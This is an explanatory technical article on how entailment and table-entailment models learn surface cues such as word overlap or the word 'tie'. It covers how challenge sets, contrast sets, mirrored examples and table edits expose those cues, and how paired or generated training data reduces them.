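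The early failures also still occur in the models that showed them. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-base with ordinary training scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% on the overlap statements that don't follow. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, got 52% on HANS from BERT-base, which called 94.7% of the statements entailed. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no entailment examples at all, scored 82%. (HANS has been public since 2019, so GPT-4o may have met parts of it in training.)

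### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A handful of examples nearly always fits several rules. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with sixteen MultiNLI examples in which entailment and a cue predicted the label equally well. They then tested both models on examples where entailment and the cue predicted different labels. One version, davinci, had only general training on text. The other, text-davinci-002, had also learned to follow instructions. The table gives the share of verdicts that followed the cue.

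| Cue | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Word overlap | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| Length of the statement | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| "No" or "not" in the statement | 41.9% | 34.7% |

The prompts were the same, so the difference comes from the models themselves. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have included similar tasks. Even so, text-davinci-002 answered according to whether a negation word was present, the cue most like "tie", about a third of the time.

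They then tried to steer the models towards the intended rule, and averaged the results over entailment, question answering and toxic comments. Stating the rule in an instruction helped text-davinci-002, which had learned to follow instructions, much more than davinci, which had not. For text-davinci-002, the instruction raised agreement with the rule by 12.2 points, more than the 9.4 points gained by replacing half of the examples with ones that contradicted the cue. For davinci, the instruction added only 1.6 points and the counterexamples 12.9.

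More examples in a prompt don't always help. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), accuracy rose with the number of examples when some resembled the test case, and fell when they all came from other subtypes.

### Stating the rule in words

Gao and colleagues used such sentences during fine-tuning, so that the model would follow the rule later without being told. They put two texts in front of each training example in turn, one stating the intended rule and one stating a misleading rule, and combined three losses:

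loss = L₀ + λ (L₊ − γ L₋)

L₀ is the usual loss on the example alone, L₊ is the loss with the intended rule in front of the example, and L₋ is the loss with the misleading rule there instead. All three use the same correct answer. Because L₋ is subtracted, training makes the correct answer less likely when the misleading rule is present. L₋ could grow without limit, so Gao and colleagues kept γ at 0.1 and capped the size of each training step.

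For the golf table, the intended rule might be "compare the values in the column that the statement names", and the misleading one "refute any statement that says two players tie". (Gao and colleagues did not test tables.)

Their clearest experiment uses arithmetic. The model is given 200 examples, such as 13 and 17 with the answer 15, that fit both "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second". The added text specifies only which number to use, so the model still has to learn the operation from the data. The test omits this text and uses pairs such as 17 and 5, for which the two rules give 19 and 3.

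| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | First number intended | Second number intended |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Intended rule in front of each example | 54.2% | 51.6% |
| All three losses, with L₋ added | 60.0% | 84.2% |
| All three losses, with L₋ subtracted | 96.3% | 100.0% |

Subtracting L₋ clearly matters here, but it is not obvious why. In these examples the misleading rule also leads to the correct answer, so the model learns to avoid an answer that its input supports. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully explain why this improves answers when no rule is present.

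The gains were smaller on tasks where the cue was imperfect, as "tie" presumably is. In one task, the model chose a diagnosis for an invented patient, and half of the training cases included an early suggestion that was right 70% of the time. When the suggestion was wrong at test time, accuracy rose from 37.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 45.2%. Simply putting the intended rule in front of the training examples achieved most of that gain, with 43.7% accuracy.

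On the HANS statements that don't follow, the method raised Llama's accuracy from 39.2% to 47.5% and Qwen's from 45.1% to 50.3%, still no better than chance. The misleading text in that experiment explicitly described the overlap shortcut. A developer would already have to suspect the word "tie" to use the method on it.

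## Tests that reveal a shortcut

A developer who suspects that a model relies on the word "tie" can change the word and the table separately and see which edit changes the verdict. Accuracy on ordinary test data can't reveal this shortcut, because the word usually predicts the right answer there too.

### A crossed test for "tie"

In the golf table, Greg Norman has 3 wins and Steve Elkington has 2. Take two statements that mean the same thing, "Greg Norman and Steve Elkington tie in wins" and "Greg Norman and Steve Elkington have the same number of wins". Then take two tables, the original and a copy that gives Elkington 3 wins. Pairing each statement with each table gives four inputs. Both statements are false for the original and true for the copy, so the verdict should change with the table and never with the wording. (This is a worked example, not a published experiment.)

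| Model | "Tie", wins unequal | "Tie", wins equal | "Same number", wins unequal | "Same number", wins equal | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the wins | refuted | entailed | refuted | entailed | 4 of 4 |
| Refutes "tie", compares otherwise | refuted | refuted | refuted | entailed | 3 of 4 |
| Refutes "tie", accepts the rest | refuted | refuted | entailed | entailed | 2 of 4 |
| Guesses | either | either | either | either | 2 of 4 on average |

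The last two models have the same average accuracy, so the developer has to check which inputs each one gets wrong. Over many such items, a model that guesses makes mistakes on every kind of input and gets all four inputs right about one time in 16. A model that refutes every "tie" never gets all four right, and its mistakes with that wording are all on true ties.

Norman and Elkington are both Australian, so the test also catches a model that accepts a tie whenever any column matches. Catching a model that always compares wins requires further items about ranks or events.

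A model's response to the table can also be too small to change its verdict. Suppose the word "tie" adds −1.5 to the log-odds of entailment, as in the earlier example, but the comparison adds only 1 when the wins are equal and −1 when they aren't. The model then gives the "tie" statement a probability of 0.38 with equal wins and 0.08 with unequal wins. Both verdicts are "refuted", as they would be if the model ignored the table, but the probability is 30 points higher when the wins are equal. The model compares the cells but gives the result too little weight.

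If the model does badly with "tie" but well with "same number", that suggests it is relying on the word "tie". If it does badly with both, the result is harder to interpret because "same" could also be a cue, and the developer would need to try a third wording. Passing shows that the model responds to these cells in these tables, but it might still fail on a table with 60 rows.

### Challenge sets

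A challenge set applies the same idea on a larger scale. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS, the test used for many of the word-overlap scores, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models were using three related rules and looked for sentences on which each rule fails.

| Rule: the evidence entails any statement that is | Evidence | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| made of its words, in any order | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
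| an unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete clause or phrase within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program filled each template 1,000 times, producing 30,000 examples. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, because a model could otherwise reject a statement such as "The book read the student" as absurd without looking at the evidence.

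Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were almost always right when the statement followed from the evidence. When it didn't, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. This gap identifies the overlap rule, because if the sentences were merely hard, the models would do badly on both kinds. People found the sentences harder than ordinary examples, and crowd workers averaged 76%. But they scored about the same on statements that follow (75%) and statements that don't (77%), so their mistakes don't come from the overlap rule. Three linguists averaged 97%.

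BERT's accuracy varied between templates, so "BERT follows word overlap" is too coarse a description. It got 39% right when the evidence was like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and the statement was "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the statement swapped the evidence's subject and object. In a sentence with "if", neither clause need be true. BERT got this right about half the time for the clause after "if", but never for the main clause.

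McCoy and colleagues counted 261 examples in MultiNLI's training set that contradict the overlap rule and 2,158 that fit it. (Tu and colleagues later counted 727 that contradict it, presumably because they matched words differently.) In 133 of the 261, the evidence contains a negation that the statement lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label those correctly by learning a second shortcut, that such pairs are contradictions, while keeping the first. The number of exceptions to a shortcut can therefore overstate how strongly training discourages it.

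A challenge set can reveal only the rules that its makers thought of, and a good score is hard to interpret once the training data contains similar examples. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new HANS-like sentences to the training data, most models did very well on HANS. But when they repeated this with some templates held back, BERT scored 0% on true conclusions from passive sentences, such as "The actor advised the lawyer" from "The lawyer was advised by the actor." The training data still contained many passive sentences with false conclusions, so BERT had probably learned to reject any conclusion from a passive.

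A challenge set for "tie" would include true statements containing the word, on which a model that relies on the word to predict the label scores close to zero. It would also need false statements containing the word, because otherwise a model that accepts every statement would get a perfect score.

### Contrast sets

McCoy and colleagues started with a suspected rule and generated sentences to fit it. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues instead started with existing test examples from ten datasets. Researchers who knew a dataset well, usually its makers, made small changes to its test examples that changed the right answer. They did this without consulting a model, and they tried to keep the rest of the wording, including any cues, the same.

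None of the ten datasets covers text entailment. The closest is NLVR2, in which a model judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true. An editor might change "twice the number of dogs" to "three times the number of dogs", or replace one of the photographs. A model that reasons should get the original and all its variants right. Gardner and colleagues use "consistency" for the share of these sets that a model gets entirely right.

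| Dataset | Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is the sentence true of the photographs? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| IMDb | Is the film review favourable? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does the opinion support the claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |

Consistency depends on the size of the sets. A model that guesses between two labels is consistent on a quarter of pairs but only an eighth of triples. NLVR2's sets have about three examples each, counting the original. If a model had NLVR2's two accuracies and made independent mistakes, it would be consistent on roughly 27% of the sets. The observed consistency of 30.1% therefore adds little information beyond the accuracies.

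The IMDb pairs are more informative. The two reviews in each pair have opposite labels, so a model that gets exactly one right has given both the same verdict. If the 93.8% also holds for the reviews that the editors chose, the model got both reviews wrong in almost no pairs, so in nearly all of the 22% of pairs that it failed, the edit did not change its verdict. The crossed test checks for the same pattern when the table changes and the "tie" statement stays the same.

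Edited examples might simply be harder. To check, team members who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original and 100 edited examples from each of four datasets. Their accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.9% on IMDb and from 95.2% to 88.4% on Quoref, a set of questions about which person a passage refers to. The model's score on Quoref fell more, by 15 points.

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". They can show that a model fails near a test example, but they can't confirm that it succeeds there, because nobody can label every small variation. They also don't reveal why a model fails. It might miss the change from "twice" to "three times" because it relies on some word in the sentence or because it can't count dogs. The edits are fairly quick to make, taking one to three minutes per example for most of the datasets.

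### Mirrored examples

A test can cancel cues in the wording without anyone having to identify them. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, did this for the dataset of arguments in which "not" gives away many answers. Each example has a claim, a reason and two assumptions, and the model must pick the assumption under which the reason supports the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all other search engines redirect to Google.

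The task gives a claim, a reason and two assumptions, and asks which assumption connects the reason to the claim. BERT's best run reached 77%, three points below people who had no training in the task. But in 64% of the examples, only one of the two assumptions contains "not", and choosing that one is right 61% of the time. When BERT saw only the assumptions, without the claim or the reason, its best run still scored 71%.

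Niven and Kao then added a copy of every example with the claim negated. When the negated claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the other assumption is correct. Each assumption is right once and wrong once, so a model that ignores the claim makes the same choice both times and scores exactly 50%, whatever words it relies on. BERT, trained on the original examples, scored 50% on average and 53% at best.

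They concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". They argue this partly by adding the 71% accuracy BERT reached from the assumptions alone, the four points it gained when also given the reason, and the two it gained when given the claim instead, for a total of 77%. This argument is weak because each figure is the best of 20 runs, and the medians don't add up that way. The median was 67.5% for the assumptions alone and fell to 57.4% with the reason added. The mirrored test is much better evidence. Even so, BERT had 1,210 training examples and five of the 20 runs failed to train, so the result is little evidence of what BERT could learn from more data.

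Mirroring doesn't remove cues that depend on the combination of claim and assumption. When Niven and Kao also added negated examples to the training data, BERT scored above chance on the mirrored test, which they attributed to such cues. Statement-only baselines can't detect these cues either.

A test for table entailment can pair each statement with two tables, one that supports it and one that contradicts it. Any model that ignores the table would give the same answer both times and score 50%.

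### Probing a table model

In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) ran several tests of this kind on one table entailment model. They used INFOTABS, which has 23,738 statements about tables taken from the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles. Each row of a table has a name and a value, such as the length, 46:06, in the table for Supertramp's album *Breakfast in America*.

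INFOTABS has three labels: "entailed", "contradicted" and "neutral", which is for statements that the table doesn't settle. Researchers can therefore test a model by deleting the row that settles a statement, which changes the right verdict to "neutral". TabFact doesn't allow this test because neither of its two labels would be right after the deletion.

RoBERTa-large, which received each table row as a short sentence, got 74.9% of the standard test set right. The same kind of model without the table got 60.5%, so the table added only 14.4 points. Random guessing among the three labels gets a third right, and the majority verdict of human annotators was right 84.0% of the time. The hypothesis's wording was enough for most of the model's correct verdicts, but that doesn't establish that the full model relied on it, so Gupta and colleagues changed the inputs.

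**Edited statements.** Gupta and colleagues replaced names, numbers, dates and similar expressions in statements, sometimes preserving the answer and sometimes reversing it. For example, changing an album's length from 46 to 56 minutes makes a true statement false. They left out neutral statements because these are hard to edit in a controlled way. The full model scored 68.9% on the originals, 69.6% after edits that preserved the answer and 51.5% after edits that reversed it. They infer that the model relies more on a sentence's structure than on its names and numbers.

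**Deleted rows.** Crowd workers marked the rows that settle each statement. After those rows were deleted, 76% of the model's "entailed" verdicts and 79% of its "contradicted" verdicts failed to become neutral, averaged over three test sets. Most stayed the same, and some switched to the opposite label. Deleting rows without knowing which ones matter would have hidden most of these failures, because usually only one or two rows bear on a statement. When Gupta and colleagues deleted rows regardless of relevance, just 6% of "entailed" and 3% of "contradicted" verdicts changed in a way that no deletion could justify.

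They also deleted table rows one at a time for 4,600 entailed or contradicted statements, and counted a row as used if deleting it changed the model's verdict. For 46% of the statements, no single deletion changed the verdict. The verdict was right for 70% of the statements, but it was both right and dependent on all the relevant rows for only 21%. The method probably understates how much of the table the model uses, because deleting a row can shift the probability without changing the verdict, and when either of two rows is enough to support the verdict, deleting only one won't change it.

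**Edited tables.** Annotators altered tables by hand so that the right answer for a statement switched between entailed and contradicted. They made 942 such examples from the standard test set.

| Model | Original table | Table edited, same answer | Table edited, answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and table | 72.0% | 69.7% | 44.0% |
| Statement only | 60.9% | 58.2% | 27.7% |

The statement-only model receives the same input before and after a reversing edit, so every verdict that was right becomes wrong. Its two scores, 60.9% and 27.7%, add up to less than 100%, presumably because it labeled some statements neutral, which is wrong both times. For the same reason, the full model's 44.0% isn't directly comparable to the 50% expected from a coin toss. Some of the new labels may also be wrong, since the annotators' cross-check put their accuracy at 86.6%.

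Gupta and colleagues compared verdicts on each original and its edited version. The full model was right only on the original in 44.9% of pairs and only on the edited version in 17.9%. By subtraction, it was right on both in about 27%, which corresponds to consistency on a contrast set.

### Wording or memory

A model that ignores an edited table may be relying on the statement's wording or on memorized facts. RoBERTa's pretraining data included Wikipedia, and so perhaps the articles behind INFOTABS. In about three quarters of the pairs where the full model was right on the original table but wrong on the edited one, the statement-only model was also right on the original, so the wording could explain those answers. Gupta and colleagues attribute the rest, 11.8% of all pairs, to memorized facts. That is plausible but not certain, because the two models were trained separately and may have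 learned different cues.

In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) tested memory more directly and on newer models. They copied a football database, changed facts that a model might know, such as players' citizenship and clubs' stadiums, and asked 214 matched questions about each version. The easiest questions require one lookup in one table, the next level requires joining tables, and the hardest adds operations such as comparing, counting or ordering by date.

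| Model | One lookup: original / changed | Joined tables: original / changed | Hardest: original / changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4% / 100.0% | 94.9% / 88.6% | 94.6% / 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0% / 100.0% | 94.9% / 84.8% | 77.0% / 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5% / 68.9% | 78.5% / 35.4% | 40.5% / 31.1% |

The two commercial models read a changed cell without trouble but lost accuracy when they had to combine several. Both models are small, and the prompt asked for a brief explanation rather than step-by-step reasoning. Wang and Liu did not count how many wrong answers matched the original database, so part of the drop could have another cause. But when they read the explanations, they found that models often justified a wrong answer with real-world facts.

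The crossed test can have the same problem. A model that had memorized Elkington's 2 wins would refute both statements for the edited table, whatever their wording. A version that edited out the real tie in wins between Norman and Janzen would reverse this bias, and a version with invented players would remove it.

### Are edited inputs a fair test?

A model might fail an edited example because the input is unlike its training data, not because it relies on a cue. Gupta and colleagues edited some tables without changing the answer, by swapping rows between tables along with the statements about those rows. *Breakfast in America* could end up with the running time of a feature film, for example. These tables are at least as strange as the ones edited to reverse the answer, yet accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, compared with 28 when the answer was reversed. The edited statements show the same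 contrast.

The control isn't perfect. A program swapped the rows, while people made the reversing edits by hand, so the two sets may differ in other ways. On tables from the training set, swapping rows cost the model 16 points even though the answers stayed the same, probably because it had memorised the original examples. Oddness clearly can matter, but it doesn't account for most of the failure on new tables. (Further training on a few hundred edited examples raised accuracy on the reversed ones at the expense of the original test set.)

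The crossed test includes a control, because it uses the edited table with both wordings. If the table's oddness caused the errors, the model should also make errors on "have the same number of wins." For "tie," a developer can also avoid editing the table, since four of the ten pairs of players in the original golf table tie in wins.

### Finding the cue in the first place

These tests only work if somebody already suspects the word "tie" or is willing to edit tables for statements of every kind. Attribution methods are meant to identify suspect words by scoring how important each word in an input is to the model's verdict, but different methods can give very different scores for the same model and sentence.

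Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested which methods to trust by planting shortcuts and checking whether the methods found them. They added made-up tokens to copies of film reviews and online comments and set each copy's label by its tokens. In the simplest case, a single token determined the label. In a harder one, the token determined the label only if a second token was also present, and in another, the label depended on the order of two tokens. The copies enlarged each dataset by 20%.

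They confirmed that the models had learned the shortcuts before testing any attribution method. On new reviews and comments in which only the planted tokens gave the label, models trained on the enlarged data scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The table gives each method's precision, the share of planted tokens it ranked at the top, on short film reviews. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads the words of a sentence in order.

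| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token plus context | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token plus context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The gradient here describes how the output responds to a small change in a token's embedding. The first method takes the length of that vector, and the second multiplies it by the embedding itself. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of inputs between a blank one and the real one. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. (The rows for integrated gradients and LIME use settings that worked fairly well, and other settings did much worse.)

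No method was best for both networks, and a method that worked with one planted token did not always work with two. On long reviews, gradient times input found the single token every time in the LSTM but had a precision of only 0.35 when context mattered. For BERT, Bastings and colleagues recommend the length of the gradient, which earlier work had dismissed as too simple. Every figure comes from a single training run.

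A model that compares the wins also uses the word "tie", unlike the planted tokens, so a high attribution score for "tie" doesn't prove a shortcut. A high score for "tie" with low scores for the two cells would be more suspicious, but Bastings and colleagues warn that such scores don't show how parts of the input interact, as the two cells do when a model compares them. Attribution can suggest which word to put through the crossed test.

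*UNMASK*, from August 2026, describes a pipeline that looks for cues in the data first and then checks whether a model uses them. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads 5,000 MultiNLI examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, for example for whether the statement contains a negation word.
2. The pipeline repairs faulty code, merges duplicates and keeps patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another. This reduced 625 proposals to ten.
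3. It takes examples that contain a pattern but have a different label from the one the pattern predicts. If the trained model doesn't choose the predicted label unusually often there, the pipeline drops the pattern.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the answer, and a second language model checks the result. The pipeline then measures how far the trained model's probability for the predicted label falls.

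BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. For instance, removing negation words from the statement lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8 points. The strongest correlation was for a word like "always" in the evidence with one like "never" in the statement, which raised the odds of contradiction tenfold. The test didn't show that either model used this pattern, and *UNMASK* presents it as a correlation that the models don't exploit. But the probability still fell by 7.4 points on average, about as much as for some patterns that the test did show were used. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the sample may have been too small to show whether the models use it.

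Rare words such as "tie" would face the same difficulty. If 1% of statements contain the word, a sample of 5,000 has about 50 of them, and the pipeline divides these between discovery and confirmation. The method also can't find a cue that no short piece of code expresses, and a rewrite can change more than the pattern it targets. (In a manual check of 100 rewrites, 94 kept the right answer.)

On film reviews, *UNMASK* found words such as "excellent" and "stupid" that strongly predict the label, but BERT depended on none of the 13 patterns the pipeline could test. Removing these patterns while preserving the sentiment changed the predicted probability by less than a percentage point on average, presumably because the model recognised the same opinion in other words. In table entailment, a similar result would not rule out a shortcut, because the rewrite changes only the wording. A model that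 refuted both "tie in wins" and "have the same number of wins" without reading the table would show no effect, so detecting its shortcut would require editing the table.

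## Training on paired and generated examples

The crossed test for "tie" keeps the statement fixed, changes the table and checks whether the verdict changes too. Developers can also add examples built this way to the training data, where the word alone doesn't help a model predict the label.

### Why pairs work

Take the golf table, in which Norman has 3 wins, Mayfair 2 and Janzen 3, and make a copy with Mayfair's and Janzen's wins swapped. Two statements with these two tables give four training examples:

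| Statement | Original table | Wins swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Norman and Billy Mayfair tie in wins. | Refuted | Entailed |
| Greg Norman and Lee Janzen tie in wins. | Entailed | Refuted |

A rule that uses only the statement gives the same verdict for both tables, so it is right exactly once in each row and scores 50%. This applies to "refute if the statement says tie", to any rule about longer phrases, and to a model that has memorised how many tournaments Janzen won. A rule that uses only the table also scores 50%, because each table comes with one true and one false statement. This matters because edited tables can look odd, and if every edit made a true statement false, a model could learn to refute any statement paired with an odd-looking table.

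The loss leads to the same result. For a statement that appears once with each label, a model that ignores the table outputs the same p both times, and its total loss is

−log p − log(1 − p)

The average loss is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.69, no better than a coin toss. In the two-input example, pairing every statement this way makes the updates to the cue's weight cancel at every step, so the weight stays at zero. The model is right on every example after the first step, compared with about 375 steps without pairs.

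The cancellation is complete only if every statement has a partner. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 "tie" statements, 800 of them false, and a developer adds partners for 100 chosen at random. About 80 of the new examples are true and 20 are false, so the share of false statements drops only from 80% to 74.5%.

As with the crossed test, pairs about wins alone can't rule out a model that always compares wins, so the training data needs pairs about other columns too.

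### Swapping names within a column

Eisenschlos and colleagues wanted pairs whose truth a model could predict with the table but not without it, and they wanted millions of them. They therefore generated the pairs from Wikipedia, with no human labels:

1. They extracted tables and split the large ones until each had at most 50 cells, which gave 3.7 million tables.
2. For each table they collected sentences from the same page, along with sentences elsewhere on Wikipedia that link to the page and mention something in the table.
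3. In each sentence they picked a name, number or date that also appears in the table, such as "Greg Norman" in "Greg Norman is Australian".
4. They replaced it with another entry of the same type from the same column, which might give "Billy Mayfair is Australian". The original sentence counts as entailed and the altered one as refuted.

The altered sentence could still be true, so if the sentence also mentions something else from the same row (here Norman's country), the program avoids replacements that share it. It would not choose Steve Elkington, who is also Australian. Grammar could also reveal which sentence is false, since replacing "Australian" with the table's entry produces "Greg Norman is United States". The program therefore uses the table's wording in the true sentence too, so that both are equally awkward.

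This produced 4.1 million pairs, but only 546,000 had a second mention to check against. In a manual review of 100 examples, the table refuted 82% of the altered sentences with such a mention and 22% of those without one. Weighted by group size, that comes to about 30%, so most of the "refuted" labels are wrong or can't be confirmed from the table. Eisenschlos described the task more accurately in the 2021 post, as recognising whether a statement had been modified. Even so, leaving out the doubtful pairs lowered later accuracy on TabFact's validation set from 75.5% to 73.6%.

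### Statements from a grammar

The second method builds statements from scratch. Each one compares two expressions about a table, following these rules:

- An expression is a column, an aggregate of a column (such as its sum, average or greatest value) or "the count" of rows. It may also have a condition, such as "when Country is Australia".
- The comparison is "is", "is greater than" or "is less than".
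- Both expressions must use the same column, or both must be counts.
- Half the time, the program replaces one expression with its value.

One statement generated for the golf table is "The sum of Earnings when Country is Australia is 2,909,311", which is true because the Australians, Norman and Elkington, earned 1,654,959 and 1,254,352. The program made one true and one false statement for each of the 3.7 million tables. These labels are reliable, unlike those for the swaps, because the program can calculate both sides of each statement.

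The grammar can also express the claim in the "tie" example as "Rank when Player is Greg Norman is Rank when Player is Billy Mayfair". To judge it, a model has to find two cells and check whether they are equal, without the word "tie" as a cue. But people don't write like this, so the model still has to learn from other data that "tie" means the two ranks are equal.

### Results on TabFact

Eisenschlos and colleagues started with TAPAS, a model already trained to fill in hidden words and cells. They trained it on the generated statements and then fine-tuned it on TabFact. The figures are median test accuracies over nine runs of the base-sized model. Simple statements mostly concern one row, while complex statements mostly concern several.

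| Extra training before TabFact | Simple | Complex | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 63.9% | 69.9% |
| Question answering (SQA) | 87.2% | 68.4% | 74.6% |
| Swaps | 87.8% | 68.9% | 75.2% |
| Grammar | 89.7% | 72.0% | 77.9% |
| Swaps and grammar | 90.5% | 72.5% | 78.5% |

A larger model with both kinds of data reached 81.0%.

The second row makes it hard to attribute the gain from swaps to the pairing. SQA, a set of about 17,600 questions about tables, has no pairs of opposite labels, yet it helped almost as much as 4.1 million swapped pairs. Much of the gain may come from more training on tables. Training on the same sentences without their partners would have separated this effect from that of pairing, but Eisenschlos and colleagues did not do this.

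The generated data also reduced the number of human labels needed. With 5% of TabFact's training statements, models trained on the grammar's examples, with or without swaps, outperformed Chen and colleagues' BERT-based classifier, which had scored 66.1% on the validation set after training on all of the statements. Models trained on swaps alone needed 10% to do the same. With 10%, models trained on both roughly matched LogicalFactChecker, which had reached about 72% with the full training set. With no TabFact labels, the best model scored 63.8%, mostly because of the swaps.

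Accuracy on statements with comparison words such as "more" and "than" rose from 62.6% to 72.3%, but remained well below accuracy on statements with none of the trigger words (82.6%). *TAPAS at SemEval-2021 Task 9* (Müller, Eisenschlos and Krichene, 2021) reports the same weakness on tables from scientific articles. Using the generated data raised the system's F1 score from 57.0 to 66.4, and further training on TabFact raised it to 68.0. But on the development set, the final system got only 58.8% of the comparisons right, its lowest score for any group, compared with 71.0% overall.

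### What nine runs agree on

With two labels, a model can be right by luck. To estimate how often this happened, Eisenschlos and colleagues counted the examples that all nine runs got right. The share rose from 24.2% without the generated data to 55.5% with both kinds, and they concluded that guessing had decreased substantially.

A simple model helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose every run knows the answer to the same share k of the examples and tosses a coin for the rest. Then

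accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

share that all nine get right = k + (1 − k)/2⁹

With the generated data, validation accuracy was 78.6%. This gives a k of 57.2% and a prediction that all nine runs are right on 57.3% of examples, close to the observed 55.5%. Without the generated data, accuracy was 69.6% and the prediction is 39.3%, far above the observed 24.2%.

Unstable training probably explains the shortfall. The baseline's accuracy varied widely between runs (half the distance between the upper and lower quartiles was 4.4 points, compared with 0.3 with the generated data). A single run that had learned nothing would roughly halve the share that all nine runs got right. So the increase from 24.2% to 55.5% reflects both less guessing and fewer bad runs. Under the simple model, the part due to less guessing is the increase in k from 39% to 57%.

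Agreement between runs also doesn't show whether they used reasoning or the same shortcut. If all nine runs labeled every "tie" statement as refuted, and 80% of those statements were false, all nine would be right on 80% of them. Those correct answers would look like knowledge by this measure.

### Cues in the generated statements

An appendix to the 2020 paper gives the results of a statement-only baseline on the generated data. Half of the statements are true, so a model that doesn't see the table should score about 50%.

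| Generated data | With the table | Without the table |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| Grammar | 94.3% | 77.8% |

The table added only 6 points for the swaps. Eisenschlos and colleagues acknowledged the bias but considered the gap large enough for the data to be useful.

These pairs keep the table and change the statement, so they hold a table-only rule to 50%, but a statement-only rule can still reach any score if the altered statements are recognizable without the table. Swaps probably make them recognizable, because many of the altered sentences are implausible. A model trained on Wikipedia may have learned that Billy Mayfair isn't Australian, and a sentence about one person often has other details that fit nobody else. The grammar has a different problem, since it can produce statements that no table could make true, such as "The lowest of Earnings is greater than the greatest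 of Earnings".

These cues probably don't account for much of the gain on TabFact, where BERT without the table scored 50.5%. But they could train a model to rely on memorised facts over the contents of the table, and this would rarely lower its score on a test that uses real Wikipedia tables.

A swap changes a name or number and leaves the word "tie" unchanged, so "tie" appears equally often with both labels in the swapped data. But fine-tuning then uses TabFact's own labels, and if "tie" appears more often with one of them, the model can still learn to predict that label from the word.

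### Editing the evidence instead

People can make the same kinds of edits more carefully. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to edit about 1,700 SNLI training pairs. Some workers edited only the evidence, and others edited only the statement. Each group wrote a version of each pair for each of the two labels the original didn't have. A revision took about four minutes and cost $0.65.

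The table shows accuracy on original test pairs and on the two kinds of edited ones. Guessing the most common label gives about 35% on each.

| Model and training data | Original | Edited evidence | Edited statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| BERT, 8,300 pairs including edits | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| BERT, 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |
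| Statement only, 500,000 ordinary pairs | 69.0% | 15.4% | 53.2% |
| Statement only, 6,600 edited pairs | 32.4% | 35.1% | 33.4% |

In the fourth row, the statement-only model's accuracy falls to 15.4% when only the evidence changes. It is still 53.2% when the statement changes instead, because new sentences written by crowd workers contain the usual cues.

Training BERT on 8,300 pairs that included edits gave higher accuracy on edited evidence than training it on 500,000 ordinary pairs, but lower accuracy on edited statements. In both cases, the test edits came from the same group of workers as the training edits. Kaushik and colleagues also checked whether a model could recognise edited examples and treat them differently. On SNLI, BERT distinguished edited pairs from originals about as accurately as always guessing "edited" would. On film reviews, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, it reached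 77.3%.

Sometimes suitable pairs already exist. VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset that Tal Schuster and colleagues released in 2021, uses Wikipedia revisions, so that one version of a passage supports a claim and a nearly identical version does not.

For tables, a program can make the edit by swapping cells. *Framework for Recasting Table-to-Text Generation Data for Tabular Inference* (Jena, Gupta and colleagues) starts with ToTTo, a dataset of more than 120,000 true sentences that describe highlighted cells in Wikipedia tables. The highlighting shows which cells each sentence depends on. If a sentence reports that Party A won 120 seats, changing "Party A" to "Party B" makes it false. Swapping the two parties' names in the table then makes the new sentence true and the old one false. Pairing each sentence with each table gives four examples, two true and two false, as with the golf table.

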